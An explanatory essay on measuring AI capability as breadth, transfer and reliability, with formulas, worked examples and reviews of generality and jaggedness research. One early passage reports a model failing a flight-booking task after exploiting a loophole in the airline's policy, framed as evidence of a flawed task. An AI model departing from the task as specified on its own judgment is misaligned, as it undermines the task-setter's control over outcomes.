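# Breadth, Transfer and Reliability as Separate Dimensions of AI Capability

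## What breadth, transfer and reliability mean

Breadth, transfer and reliability are properties of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's ability to do tasks. Breadth is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a stated level of success. Transfer is success on tasks that differ from its training tasks in ways that require a new method or answer. Reliability is success on the same task every time, even when irrelevant details change. Developers and researchers mostly report ability as a single figure, the percentage of test questions a system answers correctly. Two systems can have the same percentage but differ considerably in breadth, transfer and reliability.

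### Tasks, attempts and systems

In AI testing, a task is one problem with fixed inputs and a rule for deciding success. It might be an equation with a known solution, or a faulty program with the checks that a repaired version must pass. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, uses the word in this sense and calls each attempt at a task a trial. Evaluators need several trials because the same system may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Much of this variation comes from deliberate randomness in how a system picks its words. Some of it persists even with that randomness set to zero, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union develop methods for testing AI. One cause of the remaining variation is the way a provider's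 computers group requests.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule that evaluators use to compare AI systems. Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program that has learned to predict what comes next in text and can therefore answer questions, translate or write software. The very large body of text it learned from is its training data. If that data includes the benchmark's questions, or others in the same format, the model may score higher than it would on questions unlike those in its training data.

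A language model on its own only produces output. To make it act, developers place it inside a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), software that gives the model instructions, carries out the web searches or program runs it requests, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the work is finished. The model and harness together form an agent, and Anthropic stresses that a test of "an agent" is always a test of both. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also distinguish an agent from a deployed service, which adds infrastructure, permissions and people with responsibilities. An agent's memory or access to files depends on the harness and service around the model, so it can't be determined from the model alone.

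### Capability as an inference

Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from a system's successes and failures. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this inference needs a theory of what being capable means, and that most benchmark reports leave the theory unstated. They applied several such theories to seven openly available language models. One was item response theory, which comes from educational testing and gives more credit for right answers to hard questions. Under this theory, one model's ability rating was lower on a sarcasm test than on a word-category test, despite equal accuracy, because the word-category questions were harder.

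A single result is weak evidence that a model has or lacks a capability. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the expression of that capacity on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand how the question is worded. Similarly, a language model may assign the highest probability to the right answer but fail to answer in the required format. Some of the models that Jo and Wilson borrow from educational testing include a slip probability, the chance of failing a question despite having every skill it needs, and a guess probability, the chance of passing without those skills. We cannot tell from one attempt whether a failure was a slip or a lack of skill, or whether a success was a guess. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop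 for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis" and reserves the word capability for a pattern across groups of similar items.

A model can also fail because the task is flawed. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

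Test conditions also affect results. Evaluators adjust prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do, and this work, called elicitation, can have a large effect. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, that differences in elicitation changed results on certain agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did. The International Network warns that two companies serving the same model can deliver materially different capabilities, for instance because one allows it less text to work from or stores its parameters at lower precision.

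Jo and Wilson turn this into an equation. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of human examinations, treats a score as a true score plus random error. For AI systems they add further terms:

$$\text{score} = \text{true score on the item} + \text{wording shift} + \text{settings shift} + \text{context shift} + \dots + \text{random error}$$

Averaging over many attempts reduces only the random error. Shifts caused by the test conditions are systematic, so a phrasing that makes a model perform worse will keep doing so across repeated attempts. Running a test a hundred times under one set of conditions shows a lot about how the model performs under those conditions, but not how it would perform if they changed slightly.

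### The three dimensions in one notation

The success probability $p(t, c)$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that would succeed if the system tried it repeatedly under fixed conditions $c$. These conditions include the wording of the request, the model's settings, the harness and its tools, the time or money budget, and anything else surrounding the task.

A precedent for this is *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text. It defines capability on a task as the probability of success given what the experimenters have done to the preceding steps, which they may leave alone, supply correctly or corrupt. Each task therefore has three success probabilities, one for each condition, rather than a single overall one.

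**Breadth** counts tasks. Take a set of tasks, hold the conditions fixed and choose a success threshold $\tau$, the success probability above which a task counts as one the system can do (a task exactly at the threshold is included here). Then

$$B(\tau) = \text{number of tasks } t \text{ with } p(t, c) \geq \tau.$$

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks in a similar way but uses two success-rate thresholds. A model reliably solves tasks above the upper threshold and has practically no chance of solving tasks below the lower one, which is just above zero. It sometimes solves tasks between the two, which a single threshold would place on one side or the other.

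**Transfer** compares $p$ on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. An unfamiliar task is one that a system cannot solve by recalling or lightly adapting its training material. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a task may be new to the person who sets it and still closely resemble something in the training data. Unfamiliarity comes in degrees, which François Chollet tried to rank in 2019 with his levels of generalization. A comparison needs both averages as well as the gap between them, because a system that fails every task has no gap.

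**Reliability** describes how $p$ behaves on one task, and it has two parts. Consistency is how close $p$ is to 1 over identical attempts under fixed conditions. A small shortfall on one attempt grows over several, because the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, known as pass^k, is $p^k$ when the attempts are independent. Robustness is how far $p$ moves, and especially how low it can fall, when conditions change but the task does not. Giving the same result every time does not make a system reliable, because a system with $p = 0$ does so by always failing.

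These definitions describe behaviour and leave open what produces it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a hidden property of the system that, together with a task's difficulty, determines the probability of success. Evaluators who accept this can predict results on tasks they have never run, but they must assume that more ability always helps and that they can place tasks on a scale of difficulty. Estimating $p(t, c)$ requires only counting how often the system succeeds.

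### Three systems that all score 50%

Suppose a benchmark has five familiar tasks and five unfamiliar ones, and three systems each attempt every task ten times under the same conditions. System A always solves the familiar tasks and never solves the unfamiliar ones. System B solves each task on five of its ten attempts. System C always solves three familiar tasks and two unfamiliar ones, and always fails the other five. Each system succeeds on 50 of its 100 attempts, so all three would tie on a leaderboard that reported the average.

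| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Breadth at a 50% threshold | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Breadth at a 90% threshold | 5 tasks | 0 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Average success on familiar tasks | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Average success on unfamiliar tasks | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of three successes running, on a task it can solve | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |

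A and C differ only in transfer. Both can do five tasks, whatever the threshold, and neither fails a task that it can do. But everything A can do resembles its training data, while two of C's five tasks do not. A suits a buyer whose work consists of the familiar tasks. C is the better choice if the work keeps changing, although success on two unfamiliar tasks is weak evidence that it would succeed at a sixth task.

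B is harder to rank. It has twice the breadth of the other two at a 50% threshold and none at 90%, and both counts are correct. B may be the most useful of the three for someone who can easily check an answer and ask again, since three tries at any task will produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But someone who must act on the first answer can't rely on B for any of the tasks.

The tie has a simple mathematical source. Plot breadth against the threshold, from 0 to 100%. The area under the curve equals the sum of the success probabilities:

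$$\int_0^1 B(\tau)\, d\tau = \sum_t p(t, c)$$

For A and C, the curve is a rectangle five tasks high that runs the full width. For B, it is ten tasks high and stops halfway. The area under each curve is 5, and dividing by the ten tasks gives the average score of 50%. The average depends only on this area, so it doesn't reflect the different shape of B's curve. The curve doesn't show which tasks are familiar, so it can't distinguish A from C.

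Breadth therefore can't be measured until someone sets a success threshold. The three dimensions are distinct, because A and C can differ in transfer while having equal breadth and reliability. But they are not fully independent, because a loss of reliability will push tasks below a demanding threshold and reduce breadth. Measured transfer also depends on whether a threshold is applied. B averages 50% success on unfamiliar tasks and C averages 40%, but C solves two of those tasks at a 90% threshold and B solves none.

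Several published definitions of capability include the threshold. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance stays above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under appropriate conditions when it "tries". Such definitions suit deciding whether a system can do something. They are less suited to measurement, because a system like B then has either all ten capabilities or none, depending on the choice of threshold, which the final count does not show.

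Real test results would also be less tidy than this example, because ten attempts only estimate a success probability. A system with a true $p$ of 0.9 has about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times out of ten, so perfect records like those of A and C don't prove that a system never fails. B's results would also vary. A system with a true $p$ of exactly 0.5 succeeds at least five times in ten attempts only about 62% of the time, so an evaluator who applied the 50% threshold to the raw counts would, on average, credit B with about six tasks instead of ten.

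### The boundary between reliability and transfer

Tests of robustness and tests of transfer look alike because both change something and then check whether the system still succeeds. The test measures reliability if the task stays the same, and transfer if the change calls for a different method or answer.

Suppose a system is asked for the average speed of a train that covers 120 kilometres in two hours. Rewording the question, or adding a remark about the colour of the carriages, changes neither the method nor the answer, which is 60 kilometres an hour. If the system succeeds less often after such changes, it has a reliability problem. If the train instead stood still for half an hour of those two hours, and the question asks for its average speed while moving, the answer becomes 80 kilometres an hour and requires a step that the original did not. This version changes $t$, whereas the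 rewording changed $c$.

Jo and Wilson describe making a benchmark as, in effect, drawing a question from the space of possible questions and then drawing one phrasing from all the natural ways to put it. A second phrasing of the same question gives evidence about reliability. A second question is another task, and it gives evidence about transfer only to the extent that it is unfamiliar. Most benchmarks have one phrasing per question, often from the same few writers, so wording affects their scores by an unknown amount.

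Some changes fall between a rewording and a new task. If the 120 kilometres become 150, the method stays the same but the answer becomes 75. By the rule this tests transfer, and a system that had only memorised "60" would fail, but the change demands little of a system that has learned to divide distance by time. Other cases depend on the system. Translating the problem into Swahili is a rewording for a model with plenty of Swahili in its training data, but closer to a new task for a model with almost none. An agent that meets a new version of a familiar software tool may need only to notice a renamed button, or it may have to work out a different procedure, and the evaluator might not know which until after reading the record of the attempt. In such cases it is useful to report the change itself, with the success probability before and after it, so that a reader who draws the line elsewhere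 can still use the result.

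## Breadth: which tasks count and how coverage is scored

An evaluator needs a list of tasks to count how many a system can do. A benchmark provides one, but claims about breadth usually concern much larger sets of tasks, such as office work or everything people do with their minds, and no complete list of those exists. The evaluator therefore has to choose a sample of tasks to represent the whole set and a way to combine the results. Much of the published work on these choices comes from attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely used term for AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks.

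### Levels of performance and generality

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a table of *Levels of AGI* that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Generality, their term for breadth, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. The table divides it into only two categories. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

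*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the six levels of performance. Level 0 contains no AI. An "Emerging" general system does about as well as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as a narrow Virtuoso, while the general-purpose systems of around 2024 were rated only Emerging.

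The table in effect fixes breadth at "most tasks" and records the highest threshold a system can meet at that breadth. A system can therefore fail completely on the remaining tasks and keep its level. The thresholds are also poor guides to reliability, because they compare systems with people. A system could reach the 90th percentile on a task it fails half the time, if nine in ten skilled adults do worse.

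Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to dividing AI into narrow and general. They argue that generality comes in degrees and that forecasts of an AI agent's impact depend on how general it is. Their scale has a zero point and five levels above it.

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 Null value | No task in any domain |
| G.1 Single speciality | One task, such as one game, with no transfer even to closely related domains |
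| G.2 Task domain mastery | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 Multiple task domain mastery | Several domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones |
| G.4 Majority task domain mastery | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| G.5 Fully general | Every human cognitive task in every domain |

This scale distinguishes AlphaGo, at G.1, from a program that masters board games in general. But "mastery" has no numerical threshold, so two agents that cover the same domains share a level even if one performs far better. The lowest level is also defined partly by transfer. An agent that has mastered one game and can quickly learn a second fits neither G.1, which rules out transfer, nor G.2, which requires mastery of a whole set.

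### Ten domains and ten faculties

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) builds a score from ten domains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) cites it as one of several recent proposals and objects that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The 2026 paper's own framework, from Google DeepMind, also has ten parts, but it produces a profile instead of a total score.

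The parts are cognitive faculties drawn from research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several basic faculties. The list describes only what a system can accomplish, so it applies to systems of any design.

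To place a system on the profile, evaluators give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, be kept private so that no system has trained on them, and vary in format and in how hard people find them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms.

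Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. They write that a system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but very few people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would do so ($0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$). The real share is higher, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it is well short of half. A system could therefore outdo most people at most things, and do every job that an ordinary adult does, without meeting this standard.

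Each score in the profile can also hide weaknesses, because evaluators must combine many task results into one score per faculty, either by simple aggregation or with a statistical model such as item response theory. Memory, for example, includes knowledge of facts, recall of particular events and remembering to do something later. A system that knows a great many facts could get a high memory score even if it never remembered to do things later. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result reflects its searching more than its memory. Burnell and colleagues recommend at least giving the human participants the same tools.

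So far the framework is mostly a plan. The profiles published with it describe hypothetical systems, and tests for several faculties hardly exist. The announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), names learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. In spring 2026, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five.

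### Counting, weighting and combining

All these schemes depend on how their designers divide work into tasks or domains. Suppose that human cognitive work consists of five domains and an agent has mastered two of them, language and mathematics. That is 40% of the domains, which puts the agent at G.3. Suppose language is instead divided into reading, writing and translation, and mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics. The same agent has then mastered six of nine domains, a majority, and moves up to G.4. The tasks themselves don't determine which division is right. An evaluator can defend one by citing a purpose, such as matching how an employer divides up work, or a theory of human cognition like DeepMind's, but a different purpose or theory will give a different count.

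Choosing weights raises the same difficulty. Suppose one system scores 90% on language and 30% on vision, and another scores 60% on both. With equal weights they tie at 60%. If language counts double, the first system leads by 70% to 60%, and if vision counts double, it trails by 50% to 60%. Equal weighting is also a choice, because it depends on how the domains are divided. Splitting one domain in two doubles its weight relative to each of the others. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, note that any weighted average also assumes that performance on one problem is commensurate with performance on another. Yet scoring 75% on a set of unsolved mathematical problems is a much greater achievement than scoring 75% on a spelling test.

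An average also lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has the same average, 90%, as a system that scores 90% in all ten. A minimum rule, which takes the lowest domain score as the overall result, gives the first system 0% and the second 90%. The minimum is the better guide for work that needs every domain. A personal assistant that can do everything except remember yesterday's instructions will fail at many jobs despite its high average.

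But a minimum rule doesn't count progress outside the weakest domain, and one badly designed test can determine the whole result. Measurement error also biases the result downwards, because the lowest of ten noisy scores tends to be one that fell below its true value. If a system's true score is 90% in all ten domains and each measurement has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the lowest score will average about 85%. Publishing all the domain scores avoids these problems but doesn't give a single ranking.

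### Success plotted against difficulty

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo argue that a general system must succeed at everything up to some level of difficulty, but can fail at harder tasks. They use calculators as an example. Most people would call a pocket calculator general for multiplication even though it can't multiply numbers too long for its display, but they wouldn't say the same of one that could multiply only even numbers.

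*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) develops this idea into a measure that doesn't require dividing tasks into domains. It starts with two agents that attempt six tasks of four questions each and both get 62.5% of the questions right. The first gets two or three questions right in every task. The second gets full marks on three tasks, misses one question in a fourth and scores nothing on the last two. By the calculator standard, the second agent is the general one, although the first seems more general because its scores are even. The second is consistently good on easy questions and gets sharply worse as they get harder, whereas the first fails every question in one subject, easy or hard.

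The measure begins by giving each task a difficulty $h$, which might be the number of components in a problem or the amount of memory needed to solve it. Let $\psi(h)$ be the agent's average success on all tasks of difficulty $h$. Plotting $\psi$ against $h$ produces what Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an agent characteristic curve. Capability is the area under it:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

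Imagine an agent that always succeeds up to some difficulty and always fails beyond it. Its curve is a single step, and $\Psi$ is the difficulty at which the step drops. Its successes are spread evenly between 0 and $\Psi$, so their average difficulty is $\Psi/2$. Any other agent with the same capability must have missed some easier tasks and made up for them with harder ones, which raises the average difficulty of its successes. Spread measures this excess, and generality is its reciprocal:

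$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\, dh, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

The table applies these formulas to six invented agents, with task difficulty ranging from 0 to 10. For the flat agent, $M = \int_0^{10} 0.5h\, dh = 25$ and $\Psi = 5$, so $S = \sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$.

| Agent | Success rate | Capability $\Psi$ | Spread $S$ | Generality $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
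| Step | 100% up to difficulty 5, then 0% | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Sloping | 80% up to difficulty 5, then 20% | 5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Flat | 50% throughout | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Inverted | 0% up to difficulty 5, then 100% | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Simple | 100% up to difficulty 2, then 0% | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| Strong but patchy | 80% throughout | 8 | 4 | 0.25 |

The step, sloping, flat and inverted agents would all average 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty, but their generality differs greatly. This affects how predictable they are: someone who knows the step agent's capability can predict its result on any task of known difficulty, whereas knowing the flat agent's capability doesn't help. A less capable agent can also be more general. The simple agent does all the easy tasks and no others, yet it is more general than the strong but patchy agent, which has four times its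 capability.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found the same separation in real test results. One of their tests used letter series, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing letters of a sequence. A program that looked for arithmetic progressions had higher capability than one of the human participants but lower generality. It solved some difficult series that followed its favoured kind of pattern, and failed simple ones that followed other patterns. In a separate test 496 people attempted 23 mazes. The correlation between capability and generality, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, was only 0.03, so how capable a person was at mazes said almost nothing about how general they were. (The printed formula for the rescaling takes the square root of a negative number for any agent on the general side of zero, so the reported values presumably rest on a signed root.)

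The two measures are sometimes correlated, with a coefficient of 0.92 across humans, macaques and six image-recognition networks. The researchers warn that this test covered a small range of difficulties and that its design may have produced the correlation. Even so, on images of very low difficulty (2 or less on the study's scale), the success rates of humans and macaques always stayed above 60%, unlike those of any of the networks.

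Capability and generality scores depend on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, using two difficulty scales. One was based on how many similar flowers belong to other species, and the other on how many conditions it takes to classify a flower. On one scale, a neural network was the most capable program and a decision-tree method the most general. On the other, two different programs ranked first. Difficulty can also be measured by how many other agents fail a task, but then an agent's generality score depends on which other agents are tested.

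The curve also averages over tasks of equal difficulty, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of them from one that solves each one half the time.

### Generality as the sole basis of evaluation

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They argue that talk of intelligence introduces two dubious assumptions. "Stability" is the assumption that a fixed set of tasks will keep representing what matters, and "realism" is the assumption that a single hidden trait explains success across tasks. They also cite results in which language models that do better on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmarks don't necessarily do better in LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer.

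They illustrate the argument with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises for all three sports and succeeds. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that the sports make incompatible demands. But the successful engineer also worked from a fixed list of tasks, one that included polo. The example shows the advantage of knowing the test tasks in advance, and the result would be different if the robots then had to play tennis.

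The definition of generality changes in the course of the paper. At first it is a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, in other words a weighted average. A few paragraphs later Dhar and colleagues reject any rule that depends only on the average, because two models with equal averages may fail on very different tasks. They replace it with the reciprocal of spread and credit the 2021 measure, but their formula for spread is a different one:

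$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\, \psi(h)\, dh$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty of the model's successes. Under this formula, a perfect step agent, which always succeeds up to difficulty $L$ and then always fails, no longer has zero spread. Its $S^2$ is $L^3/12$, so its generality falls as $L$ rises, even though it has no gaps below $L$. Generality is 1.22 for the simple agent in the table and 0.31 for the step agent. The inverted agent, which fails every easy task and passes every hard one, also gets 0.31, because the formula measures only how closely the successes cluster, not whether they are at the easy end. The 2021 formula has neither defect, and the rest of the argument for looking at the shape of the curve still holds if that formula is restored.

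The paper's statistical case for testing on many tasks is also too optimistic. Dhar and colleagues conclude that with $n$ tasks and $m$ questions per task, the error in a model's estimated average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nm}$. But their derivation includes a separate error from sampling the tasks, which shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, however many questions each task has. If success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, nine randomly drawn tasks leave a standard error of 10 points, even with a million questions on each. Adding a new task therefore improves an estimate of breadth more than adding questions to an existing one.

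Generality alone is therefore not enough for evaluation. Someone also has to choose a distribution of tasks and a scale of difficulty, and both choices involve judgements about what matters. Dhar and colleagues say that evaluators need only choose a "diverse and representative" sample at the time of testing. This lets the tests change as uses change, but scores from different years may then refer to different samples, and a rise may come from the tasks as much as from the models.

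### Is generality only a bag of capabilities?

An online forum essay, *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?*, questions whether there is anything to measure beyond a list of specific abilities. In its proposed subtraction test, a collection of separate narrow models supplies every ability that people want from AGI, such as mathematical reasoning or automated research. If nothing of value is missing, generality was only a name for the list. The usual replies are that a general system would be adaptable or would transfer what it learned. The essay rejects these replies because adaptability and transfer are specific capabilities that can go on the list as well.

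The argument is right about breadth almost by definition, because breadth is a count of tasks. A thousand narrow models behind one interface are as broad as a single model that does the same thousand tasks. Which is better then depends on other trade-offs. A single model can share what it learns between domains, but the essay notes that such models are expensive to train and that learning one thing can make a model worse at another.

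The argument weakens when tasks need several abilities at once. Burnell and colleagues added their two composite faculties because a system may have every basic faculty and still be unable to combine them. A defender of the subtraction test could add the combinations to the list, but ten faculties have 1,013 combinations of two or more. A list that long is no longer a set of specific abilities that separate models could easily supply.

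Transfer also fits the list poorly because every other item names something a system can do now, whereas transfer determines what it will be able to do when it meets a task nobody listed. The essay comes close to this point when it compares System A, which has 1,000 capabilities and no transfer, with System B, which has 100 that extend to slightly unfamiliar domains. If each of B's capabilities leads to one new neighbouring capability and no further, B ends with 200 and A is still far ahead. If B can build on each gain, widening its range by 10% at every step, it passes A after 25 steps. Counting present capabilities would favour A in both cases, but the essay concludes that B's value depends on whether it can keep building on its gains, which can be tested.

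Another reply draws on the difficulty curve. The step and inverted agents have the same number of capabilities, but only the step agent can be trusted with every easy task. Generality in the 2021 sense is therefore not an extra capability, but it does describe a real property of the set, which is whether a system has the capabilities people would expect at its level. The essay's narrower complaint still holds, because nobody has shown that generality is valuable for its own sake. People want this pattern because it makes a system predictable.

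### Jaggedness

A system's ability is jagged when its successes don't follow what people find easy and hard, so it can do one task but fail another that people consider similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The best-known early evidence is a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The results no longer describe current models, but they showed that a tool that helps people with some tasks can hurt their performance on similar ones.

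Spelling is a simpler example. Before most language models receive text, software converts it into chunks that often contain several letters. Burnell and colleagues describe this process as lossy and cite the models' trouble with spelling as an illustration. A model may then write a good essay but misjudge the letters in one of its words, which would be strange in a person, who learns letters long before essays.

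Gans's model explains how a good average can coexist with bad experiences. He compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge on pylons. At each pylon the system has the right answer, and between pylons it estimates from the nearest ones, so long spans are dangerous. Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. If that person considers anything above 6 metres unsafe, they should stay off the bridge, even though its average span is only 5 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

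In the full model, tasks lie along a line and the true answer drifts randomly from one task to the next. The system knows the answers at random points with density $\lambda$. Its expected squared error is zero at those points and largest midway between them, and it averages $X/6$ over a gap of length $X$. The average gap has length $1/\lambda$, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap of average length $2/\lambda$, because long gaps contain more tasks. A user's expected error on a random task is therefore twice the error averaged across gaps. Knowing more answers reduces both errors but doesn't change their ratio.

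The factor of two appears when a benchmark gives every gap equal weight. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users do would report the error they actually meet. Users may also favour tasks on which the system has plenty of knowledge, which would shrink the difference or reverse it. However the tasks are sampled, a user can't tell from even an accurate average whether the next span is 2 metres or 8. Gans shows that a user who could see the pylons would benefit from crossing the short spans even when the bridge as a whole is too risky to cross blindly.

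Gans takes the gaps as given. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looked for a cause in neural networks small enough to check against every possible input. In each round, a network saw four records, each adding a weight to one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 mattered. A high total switched a hidden mode on, a low total switched it off, and a middling total left it unchanged. The mode set the odds for the next round, and the network had to predict those odds.

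The networks were almost perfect on ordinary sequences, with an average error less than a thirtieth of the pass mark. But on some specially constructed sequences, their predicted odds were off by as much as the full difference between the two modes, as if they had mistaken one mode for the other. Tsiokos then tested whether a simple classifier could read the totals from a network's internal state. It could read the slot 1 total 97–98% of the time, but the totals of the other slots only 5–10% of the time. The predictions needed only the slot 1 total, and training had not made even that exact. Mistakes clustered near the cut-offs between low, middling and high, where a small error in the total changes the category.

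This is one preprint about very small networks, most of them trained three times, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. The paper also cites a rival account by Shu and Wei, who attribute jaggedness to uneven training effort across abilities and to links between those abilities. Still, the experiment is evidence against missing knowledge being the only cause. When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals, some failures remained, and their number depended on the format. The networks misread between 0 and 2 of the 24,435 possible boards when each possible total had a separate input, and between 10 and 317 when the totals were supplied as plain numbers.

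## Transfer measured by learning unfamiliar tasks

Two systems that can do the same task count equally towards breadth, even if one learned it from three examples and the other needed three million. But only the quick learner gives much reason to expect success on a task nobody prepared it for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed directly measuring this ability to learn from few examples. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI benchmarks put the proposal into practice.

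### How developers can buy skill

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help them learn other things. Chollet argues that we can't infer the same about a machine that plays well. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge gained from building it was useful for much beyond similar board games. In his view, the intelligence belonged to the engineers, and the program was no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

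Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or by adding training data. The 1960s program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests because its programmer had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and written it into the program. As an example of adding data, a program could play a video game using a table of millions of situations with a good move for each, looking up the most similar situation whenever it met a new one. With a long enough table, it would play well. Lengthening the table further would improve its play without making it any better at situations unlike those listed.

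His example from the time was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Yet it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Testing on more tasks doesn't solve the problem if developers know the tasks in advance, because they can build in or train the skill each one needs. A system can therefore score high on breadth with very little transfer. Chollet concludes that evaluators have to control for a system's built-in knowledge, its training data and how much the test differs from both.

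### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some scope of tasks. The scope matters because no learner is good at everything. For example, people can find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore treats human intelligence as general only relative to tasks that people care about.

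Efficiency depends on three further quantities. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty is how much the solution to the test task differs from one that would have sufficed in training.

Chollet measures all three with algorithmic complexity. The complexity $H(x)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that produces $x$, and $H(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when it can use $y$. Let $Sol$ be the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the test, and $TrainSol$ the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training material. Then

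$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol)}{H(Sol)}$$

Generalization difficulty is the share of the full solution that a learner would still have to work out if it had found only the simplest solution to the training material. In the earlier question, a train stands still for part of its journey. If the training problems all concern trains that never stop, the simplest program for them divides distance by total time. If the full solution is 100 units long and subtracting the stop takes 20 of them, the difficulty is 0.2. If the training material is instead a single question with the answer 60, the simplest program just prints "60", which helps so little that the difficulty is close to 1. The same test question can therefore be easy or hard to generalize to, depending on the training.

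A stricter version of the formula also lets the shortest program use the system's initial state, so that knowledge built in by developers lowers the difficulty. For one task and one course of training, the contribution to intelligence is then proportional to

$$\theta \times \frac{GD}{P + E}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of skill reached, $P$ is priors and $E$ is experience, both expressed as shares of the solution's complexity. Averaging over the possible courses of training and over the tasks in the scope, with a weight for the value of each task, gives the overall figure. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.4, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needed experience of 0.1 and the other 0.4. Their ratios are $0.4/0.2 = 2$ and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, so the quicker learner gets two and a half times as much credit for the same performance.

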